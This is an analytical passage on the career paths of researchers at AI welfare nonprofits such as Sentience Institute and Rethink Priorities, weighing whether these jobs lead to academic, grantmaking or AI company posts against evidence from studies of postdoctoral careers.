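Brad Saad joined Sentience Institute in 2022 as a philosopher with his own research program. The institute supported his papers in *Philosophical Studies* and *Synthese*, though it said it wasn't their main funder. His main task was a report on the risks that future computer simulations might pose and how such simulations might help reduce other risks. In 2023, he and Ladak were among five early-career researchers to win an award from New York University for work on animals and AI consciousness, according to Sentience Institute (2023).

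Saad's next known post was senior research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. On his website, he says his past research was about consciousness and how minds cause physical events, and that his more recent interests are digital minds, catastrophic risks and the long-term future. His institute report dealt with these newer interests. The job may therefore have helped him change direction without giving up publishing in the journals that philosophy departments read.

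Saad has continued to work in the field since. The Digital Minds Newsletter lists a 2025 paper by him and Adam Bradley on how a future with AI agents could go wrong, such as through the oppression of AI systems that deserve rights. The newsletter also describes a survey of 67 experts on how quickly digital minds might multiply.

### Two ways of staying at Rethink Priorities

Laura Duffy was promoted to senior researcher at Rethink Priorities without a doctorate. Duffy's Rethink Priorities page lists a bachelor's degree in statistics and an earlier job analyzing US budget and tax policy. In 2023, Duffy worked as an executive research coordinator for Marcus Davis while contributing to Worldview Investigations. The organization listed Duffy as a researcher in November 2025 and as a senior researcher by April 2026. Duffy is second author on the first results from the Digital Consciousness Model.

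Hayley Clatterbuck, a more senior academic on the same team, worked for Rethink Priorities while an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Clatterbuck resigned from the university to be with family in Los Angeles, according to Clatterbuck's personal website. Clatterbuck kept the remote job, began some teaching at the University of California, Los Angeles, and rose from senior researcher to senior research manager between November 2025 and April 2026.

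Duffy's case shows that a larger nonprofit can promote someone who would have had trouble getting a university research post. Clatterbuck had better alternatives if the job ended. Bob Fischer, who led the team at the start, also held a post at Texas State University in 2023. A short grant at a nonprofit is much less risky for philosophers with academic jobs than for people with no other employer.

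### Leaving without a job to go to

Michael Dello-Iacovo was strategy lead and researcher at Sentience Institute from 2022 to 2024. In his undated Manifund profile, he wrote that he was looking for work in research, communications or strategy. He was also making YouTube videos about science and ethics, and hoped they might become part of his income.

He had the mix of research and management experience that small nonprofits often want. He had a doctorate in geophysics, with a thesis on using seismic methods to study asteroids, and had run Effective Altruism Australia for a year. He left the institute in the year its contributions fell by 75%, though neither he nor the institute has publicly linked the two. He may have found a job since he wrote the profile.

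Kelly Witwicki was a front-end software engineer before she co-founded Sentience Institute. In July 2018, according to the institute's *Board Meeting Minutes*, she estimated that running the organization would probably always take about 75% of her time, which left little for the literature review she was trying to finish. In November 2019 she told the board that she wanted to leave the staff early the next year and go back into tech.

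The board tentatively preferred to replace its departing executive director, a co-founder, with a part-time administrator rather than a new executive director. That suited a small group of independent researchers, but it meant her departure didn't create an opening for anyone below her. Anthis, the other founder, went on to a PhD program at the University of Chicago, and Stanford University lists him as a visiting scholar.

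Jamie Harris has had the most varied career of the nine. He was a teacher before joining Sentience Institute in the summer of 2018, and later co-founded Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work helping animals. He then worked as a grantmaker at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and at Macroscopic Ventures, one of the funders of Longview's 2025 call. He now leads a Centre for Effective Altruism team that runs online courses.

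### What carries over to the next employer

Published papers carry over to later jobs more easily than reports, as Mohorčich's early work for Sentience Institute shows. He wrote case studies of how the public received genetically modified food and biofuels, as a guide to how it might receive cell-grown meat. Entrepreneurs in the cell-grown meat industry told the institute they were grateful for the food study, but the institute hadn't had time to send its earlier reports to outside reviewers. By February 2019 he was thinking about reworking the food study for a journal.

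Mohorčich is now an assistant professor at Lehman College in New York. Lehman College's page *J. Mohorčich* still lists what modified food, nuclear power and biofuels can teach about cell-cultured meat among his research interests. It also lists his earlier teaching at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Mannheim, but not the Sentience Institute. This is a small sign that a tiny nonprofit's name may count for little at a university.

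Researchers who run experiments on language models can take their methods to the next job. A finding about one model may be out of date a year later, when the company has replaced it, but the test can still be run on the new model, and the person who wrote it can write another. In the 2024 interview about his new job, Fish said he was particularly interested in "more concrete empirical work", including tests for features that might matter to a model's welfare. A researcher who has built such tests has relevant work to show Fish's employer.

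Conceptual work is less helpful for moving into another kind of job when it answers a question that only a few philosophers ask. A paper on whether conscious experience is located in the head could help its author get a philosophy job, but a company deciding whether to let a model end a conversation would have little use for it. Work that leads to a measurement or a decision has more possible readers. For example, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 report by a team that Butlin led, turned scientific theories of consciousness into a list of properties that researchers can look for in an AI system.

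References matter a lot in a field where most people know one another, but researchers have to stay in touch to get them. Those who rely on an employer for contacts may lose their job and their contacts in the same bad year. In July 2022 Sentience Institute held a call for groups working on digital minds, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Mila in Montréal, and expected to hold two a year. Such calls give junior staff a chance to meet people who may later hire them. After a second call in January 2023, the institute was reconsidering the calls because interest had declined since the fall of FTX.

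More employers want management experience than experience in AI welfare research. Abraham Rowe, a former chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, now holds that position at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and also held it part-time at the Center on Long-Term Risk throughout 2025. Rowe isn't one of the 21 researchers, but nearly every nonprofit needs someone who can handle budgets and hiring. Researchers at a very small group may get less of this experience than they expect. Sentience Institute's founders admitted in 2019 that they should probably have waited to hire Harris, because Anthis had been too busy to give him enough time when he started. An employee in that position learns to work alone, which is useful, but doesn't learn management by watching a good manager.

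### Philosophers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers

Seven of the 21 are philosophers by training. Five of them still work at Rethink Priorities or Eleos, Saad went to Oxford, and Case's present job is unknown. Philosophers hold many of the field's senior jobs, often after a series of temporary ones. *Patrick Butlin*, a profile by the Swiss science foundation GESDA, lists four university research posts in Antwerp, London and Oxford. Foresight Institute's *Robert Long* traces Long's path from a doctorate at New York University to the Future of Humanity Institute and then the Center for AI Safety. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, so jobs at a famous university were not necessarily secure either.

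A philosopher who can also program has more choices. Derek Shiller was the lead web developer for The Humane League, an animal charity, before joining Rethink Priorities, where he is first author of the initial report on the Digital Consciousness Model. AI companies have also hired philosophers for their philosophical work. Anthropic recruited Joe Carlsmith, who has written on whether AI systems could matter morally. But there have been few such openings, and Carlsmith was already well known.

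Six others trained mainly in the social sciences. Three of them went to universities, two still work at the nonprofits, and there is no public record of where Bernard, an economist, went. Social scientists seem to have the simplest route into academia, because they can publish a survey or an experiment on attitudes to AI in psychology or human-computer interaction, whatever the reader thinks about machine consciousness. Their methods also transfer to other subjects, so a psychologist who measures concern for robots can measure trust in doctors in much the same way.

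None of the 21 biographies lists a doctorate in machine learning. Campbell comes closest, with degrees in physics and computer science and experience as an engineer. Public careers therefore can't show where a machine-learning researcher goes after two years at an AI welfare nonprofit. Job openings in 2026 suggest that such researchers would have the widest choice of next jobs, since Eleos pays nearly as much as OpenAI to attract them. Eleos also requires its visiting fellows to have done empirical research and to be able to run experiments quickly. It considers a background in philosophy or cognitive science a strong advantage but doesn't require one.

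### Are these jobs stepping stones?

Fish leads model welfare at Anthropic, Saad went to Oxford, and Harris moved into grantmaking. These careers are weak evidence that a job in AI welfare leads to a good post elsewhere, because successful people are the easiest to find. They have university pages, company titles and newspaper interviews, while someone who left for an unrelated job has little reason to mention a year at a small nonprofit. Bernard may be doing very well or may have left research. Other early staff may not appear on any surviving page.

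The numbers are also very small. If the nine leavers were a random sample, which they aren't, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 14% to 79% for the share going to universities and from almost zero to 48% for the share going to AI companies. One more departure for Anthropic would double the number going to AI companies.

Selection is a harder problem. Sentience Institute had 119 applicants for one research post in early 2023, and the top applicant would probably have done well in another job. Several people in the table had strong records before they arrived. Saad was already publishing in good journals, and Fish had his two companies.

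If these jobs changed people's careers, they most likely did so for those who arrived with fewer credentials. Duffy had a bachelor's degree and became a senior researcher. Ladak had no doctorate when he joined Sentience Institute and went on to a PhD on the same subject. Harris went from teaching to research to deciding on grants. They seem less likely than people with more credentials to have reached those positions without a first employer in the field, although each might have found a different one.

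A fair test of how these jobs affect later careers would compare people who got them with people who narrowly missed them. *2021 End of Year Summary* (Ladak, 2021) puts the number of strong candidates in one Sentience Institute hiring round at 5 to 15. If the runners-up had gone on to careers similar to that of the person hired, the job would have added little, but nobody has published what the runners-up did next.

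Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) made this kind of comparison for university researchers in *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*. They studied people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000, comparing applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, who should have been about equally able. Winning a fellowship led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. This is much smaller than the gap between winners and all unsuccessful applicants.

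The effect could be larger in AI welfare, because someone Sentience Institute turned down in 2021 had very few other employers to try, while a rejected biologist can usually find another laboratory. It could also be smaller, because a fellowship from a famous agency impresses people who have never heard of Sentience Institute.

For fixed-term research in general, *Postdoc Publications and Citations Link to Academic Retention and Faculty Success* (Duan et al., 2025) followed the careers of more than 45,000 researchers and found that about 41% of postdocs left academia. Researchers who changed topic moderately between their doctorate and their postdoc tended to do better than those who changed it very little or a great deal. By that standard, moving into AI consciousness is sensible for a philosopher of mind and riskier for a geophysicist. Dello-Iacovo and Saad fit this pattern, but two cases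 are too few to confirm it.

Time in a temporary post can also lower later earnings. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Training on Early Careers in Biomedicine* (Shulamit Kahn and Donna Ginther, 2017) found that former postdocs earned roughly a fifth less over the first 15 years after their doctorate than people who went straight to work. Part of the reason was that employers outside universities paid little or nothing extra for the postdoctoral years. An AI welfare researcher who wants to join an AI company could face the same problem after two years of purely conceptual work, while experiments on current models would be closer to what those companies already pay for.
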